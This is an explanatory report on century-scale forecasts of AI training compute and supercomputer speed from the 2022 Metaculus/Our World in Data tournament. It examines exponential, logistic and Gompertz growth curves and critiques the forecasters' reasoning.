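# Forecasts of computing cost and availability in 2122: exponential growth, J-curves and S-curves

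## What was asked about 2122 and how computing is measured

Few forecasts of computing reach a century ahead. In October 2022, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global development, invited people to predict 30 measures of human progress as far out as 2122. The two that concern computing are the amount of computation used in the largest AI training run and the speed of the fastest supercomputer.

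Metaculus reported the results in February 2023. It wrote that the more optimistic forecasters "tended to bet on continued exponential growth", meaning growth by a constant percentage every year. They also allowed that "diminishing economic returns, carrying capacities, and laws of physics" might give "S-curves rather than J-curves". A J-curve keeps steepening, while an S-curve looks the same at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Which one computing follows may matter little over ten years, but it matters enormously over a hundred. A quantity that keeps growing 50% a year is 58 times larger after a decade and about 4×10¹⁷ times larger after a century.

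### Units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of computing, as litres measure an amount of water. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output, and the total FLOP this takes is the model's training compute. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the total was nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (a one followed by 27 zeros), according to New York Times figures cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Outsiders usually have to estimate these totals, and sources don't always agree on which training run is the largest. In September 2026, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

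Those two figures differ by a factor of two, which is small on this scale. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-1, from 2018, took 1.8×10¹⁹ calculations according to the same New York Times series. Astra took about fifty million times as many, an increase of between seven and eight orders of magnitude in eight years.

FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Many people write FLOPS for the speed and FLOPs for the amount, and Metaculus used both in one list of questions. The fastest machine on the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, LineShine would need more than 14 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP.

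A computer's measured speed also depends on the test. The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, in which a computer solves a large, dense set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Computers work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. On a test that permits them, LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its official score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*. On another test, which depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory, Xinhua reports 0.022 exaflop/s. The highest of these results is 360 times the lowest. Raw speed also doesn't capture everything a user gets. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that performance in running finished AI models can improve much more than FLOP/s would suggest. These differences matter little in a forecast that spans dozens of orders of magnitude, but they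 often matter when comparing two particular machines.

Price-performance is the amount of computing a dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar. A present-day figure can be estimated from the largest known AI data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and $35 billion in capital costs. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) rates it at 1.979×10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so the site has a rated speed of about 1.4×10²¹ FLOP/s. If the site runs for four years and turns 40% of that speed into useful work (both numbers are plausible guesses), it would do about 7×10²⁸ FLOP, or 2×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Including electricity and staff costs would lower the figure, and a longer working life would raise it. Some authors avoid these guesses by quoting FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price,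 about 4×10¹⁰ in this case, which is a different quantity and easy to mistake for FLOP per dollar.

### How spending, price and supply fit together

Two equations connect these units. For a single model:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

At 2×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $500 million. Epoch AI converts training FLOP into dollars to compare what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on final training runs with what they spent on computing for all research and development.

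The equation is true by definition, so using it to forecast requires a growth rate for each factor. These rates multiply. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that FLOP per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, more than three quarters of the recent growth in compute came from larger budgets and less than a quarter from cheaper computing. This split matters for a century-long forecast because budgets and chips may reach their limits at different times.

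For all the computing in the world, or for any part of it:

total supply = number of chips × speed of each chip × time in use

For example, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Nvidia rates an A100 at 3.12×10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the chips would have done 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. If they averaged a third of their rated speed, the run took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

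The two equations can be written as one. If a chip costs *p* dollars, spending *S* dollars buys *S*/*p* chips. If each chip works at speed *s* for a time *t*, together they do *S* × (*s* × *t* / *p*) FLOP, and the part in brackets is FLOP per dollar. (This leaves out electricity, which would go into *p*.) Computing gets cheaper when chips get faster, last longer, sit idle less, or fall in price. It gets more plentiful for any of those reasons, and also when people spend more.

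Applied to the whole world, the supply equation shows that a record training run uses a small share of all AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s for AI by the end of 2025. At 40% of rated speed, those chips do about 5×10²⁹ FLOP a year, about 500 times the amount used to train GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI supply at the end of 2025 for everything it does, including serving its users. The largest run's share of the total could rise or fall over a century, and the equation does not determine which.

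### The tournament

Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* opened in three batches of ten questions on 12, 19 and 26 October 2022. Forecasters predicted each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus chose the measures with Our World in Data and the project's funders. They wanted series with recent data, global scope and a single trend line, on topics for which a question would still be plausible at all five dates. The 28 questions not covered in this report ranged from world population to the number of chickens slaughtered for meat.

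The public tournament was open to Metaculus's whole community of more than 2,000 people, though an average question drew only 19 of them. Metaculus also engaged nearly 20 Pro Forecasters, who ranked in the top 2% of the platform by accuracy, had at least 75 resolved questions and a year of experience, and had to explain their reasoning in writing. The Pros forecast 20 of the 30 measures, including both computing measures, with at least ten Pros on each. Metaculus published the median of the Pros' forecasts and, for the public tournament, a weighted aggregate that gives more influence to people with better records.

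The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt the month after the launch. A reader of the announcement asked whether prizes would still be paid if the grant were clawed back, and Metaculus answered that they would. Of the $20,000 in prizes, $8,000 went to accuracy on the 2023 questions and $8,000 to accuracy on the 2025 questions. The remaining $4,000 rewarded good written comments on the three later dates. No one could therefore win money for an accurate forecast of 2122, and hardly anyone who took part could expect to live to see the result. The prizes did encourage careful argument about that year, so the written reasons probably deserve at least as much attention as the medians.

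### The two computing questions

The AI question, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022), concerns the largest training run "by" each of the five years. The word "by" makes the answer a running record, so it can stay the same but can't fall, even if every laboratory stops training large models in 2060. The word "estimated" also matters, because outsiders often have to work out the figures themselves.

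Metaculus' *What will be the speed (in FLOPS) of the fastest supercomputer* (2022) concerns the fastest machine on record in each year. Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026) takes its data from the TOP500 and defines each year's entry as the highest sustained Linpack speed. The ranking omits machines whose operators don't publish a benchmark result, and forecasters in 2022 were already discussing rumored Chinese machines of that kind. A larger omission is the biggest AI data centers. The scientific-computing paper *Ride the Wave* describes "AI factories" much larger than the fastest TOP500 machines, by a margin that widens each year. On paper, New Carlisle is about 600 times as fast as LineShine, although a good part of that ratio comes from comparing 8-bit arithmetic with 64-bit. The supercomputer forecast therefore covers one class of machine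 rather than all the computing the world will have.

Metaculus will settle the 2122 supercomputer question in April 2123 and the 2122 training-run question in April 2124. Under its standard rules, it uses the earliest credible figure from Our World in Data and ignores later revisions. If Our World in Data no longer reports the number, Metaculus may use another credible source or declare the question ambiguous, leaving it with no official answer.

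Neither question is about price, yet Metaculus introduces the 2122 answers on AI training as predictions about "the cost and availability of computing resources". The answers give some indication of availability, since the size of a record run partly reflects how much computing one developer can get. But working out a price from them requires a separate estimate of spending. For example, a hypothetical forecast of 10³⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2122 is consistent with a developer spending $10 billion at 10²⁶ FLOP per dollar, or with a government spending $10 trillion at 10²³ FLOP per dollar, a price a thousand times as high. The tournament's nearest measure, annual investment in AI companies, can't supply that estimate because it counts the money investors put into firms rather than what anyone pays for a training run.

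### Forecasts for a world that survives

Both computing questions resolve as ambiguous if humanity goes extinct or no longer has a developed society. Metaculus defines extinction as a human population below 5% of its previous peak, and the end of developed society as world GDP below $100 billion in 2021 dollars, which is less than a thousandth of its present level. Only the questions on total population and GDP were exempt from this rule. Metaculus explains that without it, very good and very bad outcomes would look alike. For example, there could be zero deaths from terrorism in 2122 because the world is at peace or because nobody is left.

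The forecasts are therefore conditional on survival, and that condition matters. On the population question, forecasters put a 16% chance on there being fewer than 500 million people in 2122, a population close to the 5% threshold. If all of that 16% consists of ruined worlds with hardly any computing, the median of a computing forecast for surviving worlds would be at about the 58th percentile across all worlds.

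But the rule probably also excludes some worlds with a lot of computing. Metaculus counts as human only those who could reproduce with people of 2022, so a future in which most minds run on machines, or in which genetic engineering has changed nearly everyone, also counts as extinction. Such a future might have more computing than any other. The GDP threshold, however, is low enough that very poor worlds still count. If a world has lost the ability to build chips but still produces $200 billion of goods a year for a billion people, the question resolves normally, so a forecaster who takes that possibility seriously has to include it at the bottom of the range.

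## Exponential, J-shaped and S-shaped growth

Whether computing follows an exponential curve, a J-curve or an S-curve depends on whether and how its growth rate changes. Let *x* be the quantity of interest, such as the FLOP in the largest training run, and let d*x*/d*t* be its increase per unit of time. The growth rate is d*x*/d*t* divided by *x*, which is the increase as a fraction of the current amount.

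### The growth equations

In exponential growth the rate is a constant, *r*:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*

A quantity that grows exponentially follows *x* = *x*₀e^(*rt*), where *x*₀ is its starting value, *r* is its continuous growth rate and *t* is the time in years. It doubles every (ln 2)/*r* years, however large it gets. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then *r* is ln 5, or about 1.61 a year, and the doubling time is about five months. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, each doubling adds the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

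The logistic equation multiplies the exponential rate by the fraction of room left below a ceiling *K*:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*)

When *x* is tiny compared with *K*, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *x* approaches *K*, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows towards zero. One way to solve the equation is to use the ratio *x*/(*K* − *x*), the room used divided by the room left, which grows exponentially at rate *r* throughout. Solving for *x* gives *x* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *t*₀ is the time at which *x* reaches *K*/2. The curve gets steeper up to that midpoint, the inflection point, and flatter afterwards.

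In a Gompertz curve, the growth rate itself decays over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *r*₀e^(−*at*)*x*

The shrinking rates add up to a finite total, *r*₀/*a*, so *x* levels off at a ceiling of *K* = *x*₀e^(*r*₀/*a*). An equivalent form of the equation is d*x*/d*t* = *ax* ln(*K*/*x*), so the growth rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude between *x* and the ceiling. A Gompertz curve has its inflection point at *K*/e, about 37% of the ceiling. The Gompertz and logistic curves belong to a wider family, for which *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) gives the inflection point as (*q*/(1 + *q*))^*q* of the ceiling. This fraction is one half for the logistic curve, where *q* is 1, and falls towards 1/e as *q* increases. A forecaster who knows that a curve is at its inflection point therefore still needs to know which member of the family it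 is to work out the ceiling.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*^(1+*ε*), with *ε* greater than zero

The growth rate is now *rx*^*ε*, which rises as *x* rises. Each doubling takes 2^(−*ε*) times as long as the one before. If *ε* is 1 and the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Even a small *ε* makes *x* reach infinity in a finite time, about 25 years if the initial growth rate is 50% a year and *ε* is 0.1. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola can describe growth only for a limited period. Some people expect AI that improves its own hardware and software to produce such a period.

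### The J, the S and the carrying capacity

The letters come from population ecology. As University of Minnesota's *Population Growth and Regulation* explains, a population with unlimited resources traces a J on an ordinary chart, while one with limited resources traces an S. (Economists also use "J-curve" for a dip followed by a rise, as when a country's trade balance worsens after a devaluation and then improves.)

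Ecologists call the ceiling *K* the carrying capacity. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic equation for human populations in 1838, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed derived it again in 1920. The earliest example of the term "carrying capacity" in Sayre's *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity* is from an 1845 American government report on shipping duties, where it meant the cargo a steamship could hold. By the 1880s people were using it for the number of livestock that land could support. Eugene Odum applied it to *K* in his 1953 textbook *Fundamentals of Ecology*.

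Sayre objects that a fixed carrying capacity suits a ship much better than an ecosystem or a planet. World population supports his objection. Odum cited a logistic fit that put its ceiling at 2,645 million people, and there are now more than 8 billion. Odum had added the condition that the carrying capacity must not rise, but it did. He also warned against fitting S-curves without evidence that the factors in the equation control the population.

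Both cautions apply to computing. An electricity supply that limits computing in one decade may be several times larger in the next, because people can build power stations, but a limit that follows from the laws of physics does not change. Anyone who uses a logistic curve to forecast computing in 2122 therefore has to specify which kind of limit *K* represents.

### Why early data fit both curves

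The logistic equation shows how little warning a ceiling gives. The table follows a quantity that starts out growing at 50% a year.

| Current size | Growth rate as a share of *r* | Growth per year | Years until *K*/2 | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K*/100 | 99% | 49% | 11.3 | at least 17 times current size, no upper bound |
| *K*/10 | 90% | 44% | 5.4 | 6.7 to 20 times current size |
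| *K*/2 | 50% | 22% | 0 | 1.8 to 2.2 times current size |

The last column assumes that a forecaster knows the initial growth rate and can measure how much of it remains to within five percentage points. Rearranging the equation gives *K* as the current size divided by the fraction of the growth rate already lost. At *K*/100 that fraction is 1%, well below the measurement error, so the data are consistent with a ceiling 17 times the current size or with no ceiling. At *K*/10 the estimate is still uncertain by a factor of three, and the midpoint is only about five years away, or 16 months for something growing fivefold a year.

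The size of the quantity is no more informative than its growth rate. A logistic curve falls below the exponential it started on by the same percentage as its growth rate has dropped, so at *K*/10 it is 10% lower. That gap is 0.05 orders of magnitude, too small to see on a logarithmic chart that spans twenty. The gap reaches a factor of two only at the midpoint, and the two figures for the largest known training run already differ by that much.

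On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve stays almost straight until the last order of magnitude below its ceiling, while a Gompertz curve bends from the start. Suppose both start twelve orders of magnitude below the same ceiling, growing at 50% a year. When each has climbed six orders of magnitude, the logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by a millionth and the Gompertz curve's by half. After a century, a pure exponential would have grown by a factor of 4×10¹⁷. The logistic curve would have grown by a factor of 10¹², after reaching half the ceiling in year 68. The Gompertz curve would have grown by a factor of about 2×10⁹, leaving it nearly three orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

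Mistaking one curve for the other can cause very large forecasting errors. Halfway up the Gompertz curve, measured in orders of magnitude, the growth rate has halved. Someone fitting a logistic would take this for the logistic's midpoint and put the ceiling at twice the current level, when the true ceiling is a million times the current level.

A long straight line on a logarithmic chart is evidence against a Gompertz curve. If a quantity rises by seven orders of magnitude while its growth rate drops by no more than a tenth, a Gompertz ceiling would have to be at least 70 orders of magnitude above the starting point. But the line is not evidence against a logistic curve whose ceiling is two orders of magnitude above the latest value. Choosing between an exponential and a logistic for the coming century therefore requires information from outside the series, such as how much electricity is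 available or how small a transistor can be.

### How badly people estimate ceilings

In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that growth curves had remained popular over the previous decade.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is hard to predict the ceiling of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, from early data. Such data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow it down. In the worst case, they contain none. For example, if growth were exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and began to slow only then, even an infinite number of perfect measurements below that level would fit every sufficiently high ceiling equally well.

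They also ran a test in which the curve was known to be logistic, with a ceiling of 1. They took five measurements before the midpoint, added random noise, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04 and the standard deviation was 0.19.

The error was only 12% in a test that favoured the method, which assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. The true ceiling was 1, the middle of that range, so a forecaster could have guessed it exactly without using the data. No one forecasting computing for 2122 can rule out in advance ceilings more than twice the true one. Sandberg and colleagues also note that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification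 using information geometry* (2021) describes a similar problem in simulated logistic data, where measurements from the early and middle parts of the curve left an "extremely wide confidence region" for the carrying capacity.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and tabulated the errors. Their rule of thumb applies only when the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Estimates of the largest training runs are less accurate than that, and no one knows whether they cover half of the curve.

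*A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (2014) is more optimistic. It argues that forecasters can find the ceiling, *K*, early by identifying when the curve's acceleration peaks. On a logistic curve, this happens at 21% of the ceiling, so multiplying the level at that point by 4.7 gives *K*. The method works if the curve is known to be logistic and the data are smooth enough to show changes in acceleration. If acceleration is still rising, the method shows only that the ceiling is more than 4.7 times the current level.

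The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low and too early. According to *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs flatten a curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates drift towards a ceiling of twice the current level, with the inflection point close to the present. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound. They also pass on Theodore Modis's remedy, which is to weight the data in several ways and keep the fit with the highest ceiling. Modis reported in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical data.

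Real forecasts show the same bias. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper on COVID-19 used a logistic model to forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many. The forecasters were right that a ceiling existed, since oil and the number of people a virus can infect are both finite, but they misjudged its height and when it would start to matter.

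### A recent test on AI capabilities

A dispute from 2026 shows how quickly this can happen, although it concerns what AI can do rather than how much computing it uses. METR, a research nonprofit, measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a human professional needs to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They caution that the comparison isn't rigorous, partly because METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while they fitted the horizons themselves.

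A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the fitted curve passed near that value, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. Ge, Bastani and Bastani posted their paper in February 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is nearly twice the implied ceiling, so the S-curve failed within weeks of the paper's posting, although it had fitted the past much better.

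Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this episode to argue that, although every exponential eventually bends, it needn't bend when someone analyses it. That seems right, but the episode doesn't show that the exponential will last. Ge and colleagues said that the data alone couldn't rule out either curve. They also proposed a second model, with two S-curves, whose forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the Mythos result came too early to test that model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and did not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, which ends in May 2026. METR rejects a logistic fit for the reason the equation suggests: with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. It also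 found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

### S-curves inside an exponential

Total computing can also keep growing exponentially while one of its components follows an S-curve. Training compute, for example, is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, so its growth rate *r* is the sum of theirs. If chips stopped getting cheaper but budgets kept growing at their recent pace, compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving, it would grow 1.4-fold a year. Either change would make the line on a logarithmic chart less steep, but not flat. Some components have obvious ceilings. A chip that turns 40% of its rated speed into useful work can improve that share by a factor of 2.5 at most, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

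Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, notes that extra transistors stopped making a single processor usefully more capable about a decade earlier. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they put several processors, or cores, on each one. Végh cites Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, who argue that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is an S-curve and "one small component" of a computing ecosystem that grows exponentially.

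Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about how long a total can outgrow its components in the simplest case, where the total is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first every component is growing and the total rises exponentially. Each time a component passes its inflection point, the total's growth rate falls by that component's share. After the last inflection point, the total is within a factor of four of its ceiling. A fixed set of technologies therefore produces a line that bends gradually on a logarithmic chart, more like a Gompertz curve than a logistic.

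Steady exponential growth requires new technologies to keep arriving. If one arrived every five years and each multiplied computing by ten before levelling off, the total would grow by an average of 58% a year, and twenty such technologies would add twenty orders of magnitude in a century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that computing has grown through such a succession of technologies, which Modis disputes. If new technologies stopped arriving, the total would level off within about the time one technology takes to mature. Until then, past growth would look the same as if new technologies were going to keep arriving.

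## How the forecasters reached their numbers for 2122

One of the most common ways to forecast the supercomputers of 2122 was to measure how fast the record had been rising, pick a growth rate and compound it for a century. Metaculus quoted several Pros at length, and their comments contain enough detail to redo the arithmetic. Its text doesn't state the quartiles of the 2122 forecasts, so the group's numbers for that year can't be quoted exactly. (The quartiles are the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, the values below which a forecaster puts 25%, 50% and 75% of the probability.)

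### Three growth rates

The most detailed comment comes from a Pro who started with the 2022 record of 1.1×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, held by the American machine Frontier. For the median, this forecaster applied growth of 1.53x a year, the average from 2011 to 2022. For the 75th percentile they used 1.74x, the average since 1993, which is as far back as the series from Our World in Data goes. Their 25th percentile corresponded to 1.3x, and the published comment gives no historical basis for it. Compounding the three rates gives these speeds in FLOP/s:

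| Growth per year | Used for | 2032 | 2052 | 2122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 25th percentile | 1.5×10¹⁹ | 3×10²¹ | 3×10²⁹ |
| 1.53x | median | 8×10¹⁹ | 4×10²³ | 3×10³⁶ |
| 1.74x | 75th percentile | 3×10²⁰ | 2×10²⁵ | 10⁴² |

Small differences in annual rates compound into very large differences over a century. Rates of 1.53x and 1.74x a year lead to results that differ by a factor of 3.6 after ten years and about 400,000 after a hundred. By 2122, the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by more than twelve orders of magnitude.

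The Pro preferred the lower historical average because chips were improving more slowly than before. By their reading of a Wikipedia chart, transistor density grew 45-fold from 1994 to 2004, 26-fold in the next ten years and 20-fold in the last ten. Manufacturers had tried to compensate with larger chips and more cores, so it made sense to the Pro that supercomputers were also improving more slowly.

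However, the forecast uses the slower rate without assuming any further slowing. The Pro's two averages imply that the record grew about 1.88x a year from 1993 to 2011 and 1.53x a year after that. The yearly gain, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by a third. A Gompertz curve would continue that decline, and one fitted to these two averages reaches only about 3×10²³ FLOP/s in 2122. That is 13 orders of magnitude below the Pro's median and about six below their 25th percentile. Two averages are far too little data to justify such a curve, and one large burst of investment could make it wrong. But it is a fairly natural way to extend the same history, and its result is well outside the range that the three constant rates produce.

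### Checking the rates against cost

The same Pro checked how much more each record machine would have to cost. They assumed that the price-performance of processors had grown 1.35x a year between 2006 and 2021, or 20-fold per decade. They concluded that spending on the top machine would have to rise by about 20% and 40% a year for the two higher growth rates. They thought 20% seemed more reasonable, which was another argument for using 1.53x as the median.

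The Pro seems to have subtracted 35% from 53% and from 74%. Growth rates multiply, so the growth factors should be divided instead. Spending then grows by 13% a year (1.53/1.35) or 29% a year (1.74/1.35). Subtracting makes fast growth look more expensive than it is. It also obscures the fact that the 25th percentile, because 1.3x is less than 1.35x, requires either budgets that shrink by about 4% a year or chips that improve more slowly than they did before 2022.

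A bigger problem is that the Pro judged these rates one year at a time. Over a century, growth of 13% a year multiplies the budget by about 270,000. If the record machine of 2022 had cost $500 million, its successor in 2122 would cost nearly $140 trillion, roughly what the whole world now produces in a year. At 29% a year, the budget would grow about 100 billion-fold. The cost check is therefore good reason to believe the median rate for a decade or two, but it also gives reason to doubt that the rate could hold for a hundred years unless price-performance improves faster or the world economy becomes enormously larger.

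Forecasters in 2022 also disagreed about how fast AI budgets would grow. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with Epoch AI's assumptions. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on training would grow 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%. Epoch AI later estimated that spending was growing 3.5-fold a year, so even the higher range has been too low so far.

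### Eighteen more orders of magnitude

After extrapolating, the Pro raised the results for the later dates, adding three orders of magnitude "more than expected" for 2052 and writing "+18 orders of magnitude" for 2122. If both are additions to the bare extrapolation, the median becomes about 4×10²⁶ FLOP/s in 2052 and 3×10⁵⁴ in 2122. Growth would then average 1.9x a year until 2052 and 2.5x a year afterwards, so the straight line on the logarithmic chart would become a J-curve. The 2122 median would still be far below the 10⁹⁰ operations per second that forecasters cited as a possible limit for the entire universe.

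"+18" could also mean the total increase since 2022, because growth of 1.53x a year for a century comes to 18.5 orders of magnitude. The median for 2122 would then be about 10³⁶, close to the bare extrapolation. If the three extra orders of magnitude for 2052 still apply, growth would have to slow to less than 1.4x a year after that date, and the curve would bend the other way. The phrase about 2052 makes the first interpretation more likely, but I am uncomfortable relying so heavily on one phrase, because the two possible medians are further apart than the Pro's 25th and 75th percentiles.

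The Pro also gave some weight to growth stalling from 2052, but didn't say how much in the published comment. If growth did stall, the fastest computer in 2122 would be no faster than the one in 2052, at 4×10²³ FLOP/s or perhaps a thousand times that.

### Weighing separate scenarios

Another Pro began with distinct futures. In their base case, progress continues to roughly 10⁴² FLOP/s before physical limits or practical considerations make it pointless to build larger unified machines, perhaps because distributed systems work better. They thought such obstacles might not exist, or that AI might overcome them, so they also put substantial probability at the very top of the range. They gave "non-trivial probability" to the very bottom in case civilization survives but loses the ability to maintain and operate supercomputers.

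The base case is an S-curve with a ceiling of 10⁴² FLOP/s, but the ceiling hardly matters before 2122. Reaching it from Frontier's performance in a century takes growth of 1.74x a year, the same rate that the extrapolating Pro used for the 75th percentile. At that rate, performance reaches the ceiling just as the question resolves, so a forecaster who expects an S-curve can give the same number for 2122 as one who expects an exponential.

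Forecasters on Metaculus can combine several weighted curves, which the Pros call components, into one forecast. The Pros also used components for nearer dates. One Pro added a low component for 2032 to allow for an economic crisis or an invasion of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of semiconductors. For 2052, a Pro lowered the median somewhat to allow for a disaster that stops progress or leaves nobody able to run such machines.

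Mixing scenarios is sensible when the century could go in quite different ways, but quartiles hide much of the result. Suppose a forecaster gives 65% to a base case, 20% to a much higher outcome and 15% to a regression. The 25th percentile of the whole forecast is at about the 15th percentile of the base case, and the 75th is at about the 92nd. Both are inside the base case, so a chart of the quartiles shows neither the regression nor the much higher outcome. A regression noticeably affects the lower quartile only when its probability is close to 25%.

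This probably explains an odd statement in Metaculus's summary of the supercomputer forecasts, which says that even the lowest ranges for 2122 exceed the forecast ceiling of 50 years earlier. The tournament had no question for 2072. If Metaculus meant 2052, the statement is true of the extrapolating Pro's quartiles, because their 25th percentile for 2122 is well above their 75th percentile for 2052. It can't be true of the complete forecasts of people who allowed for stagnation or regression.

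Some Pros also doubted that "the fastest supercomputer" would still mean much. They imagined small, efficient devices that join together for a large computation and separate afterward. The record would then depend on how many devices someone chose to connect, and on whether the TOP500 or its successor counted them as one machine.

### Zetta-scale and yotta-scale

Forecasts for earlier years give a better idea of the growth the Pros had in mind. One Pro gave about a 20% chance that a zetta-scale machine (10²¹ FLOP/s) would be on the list in 2032, and was about 75% confident that a yotta-scale machine (10²⁴ FLOP/s) would exist by 2052. Metaculus repeated both figures in its summary of what forecasters expected, though they match this one person's comment.

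To reach zetta-scale by 2032, the record had to nearly double every year from 2022, so a 20% chance was generous by historical standards. Reaching yotta-scale by 2052 requires growth of 1.58x a year from 2022. At the recent rate of about 1.5x, the record would be around 6×10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 2032 and would then have to grow by at least 1.62x a year. The Pro expected growth to speed up somewhat because of AI-related improvements in hardware and software. Without that speed-up, yotta-scale by 2052 is slightly less likely than not, because extrapolating at 1.53x a year falls short by a factor of about 2.6.

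The Pros also checked their numbers against other questions on the platform. One noted that 22 forecasters had put the first machine capable of 10²¹ FLOP/s in late 2038. Another found the forecasts for 2030 too inconsistent to rely on. Later community estimates show the inconsistency. The estimate was April 2034 for Metaculus' *When will the first zetta-FLOPS performer appear?* (2021) and November 2036 for a very similar question about "zettascale computing". For June 2030, the median in Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) was 49.9 exaflops, with quartiles of 20.1 and 113.9. The extrapolating Pro's three rates give about 9, 33 and 92 exaflops for that date.

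Community estimates of this kind have been too early before. Greg (2017) asked Metaculus users *When will the first exaflop performer appear?* They settled on August 2020, but the milestone came in May 2022.

### From ten-month doublings to the pace of chips

The Pros expected AI training compute to double about every ten months, or grow 2.3x a year, for at least the next few years. Several expected this growth to slow after 15 to 20 years because of physical limits and diminishing returns from extra operations. In the long run, the Pros expected growth to fall to the rate at which chip price-performance improves, possibly starting between 2025 and 2040, which implies that budgets would eventually stop growing.

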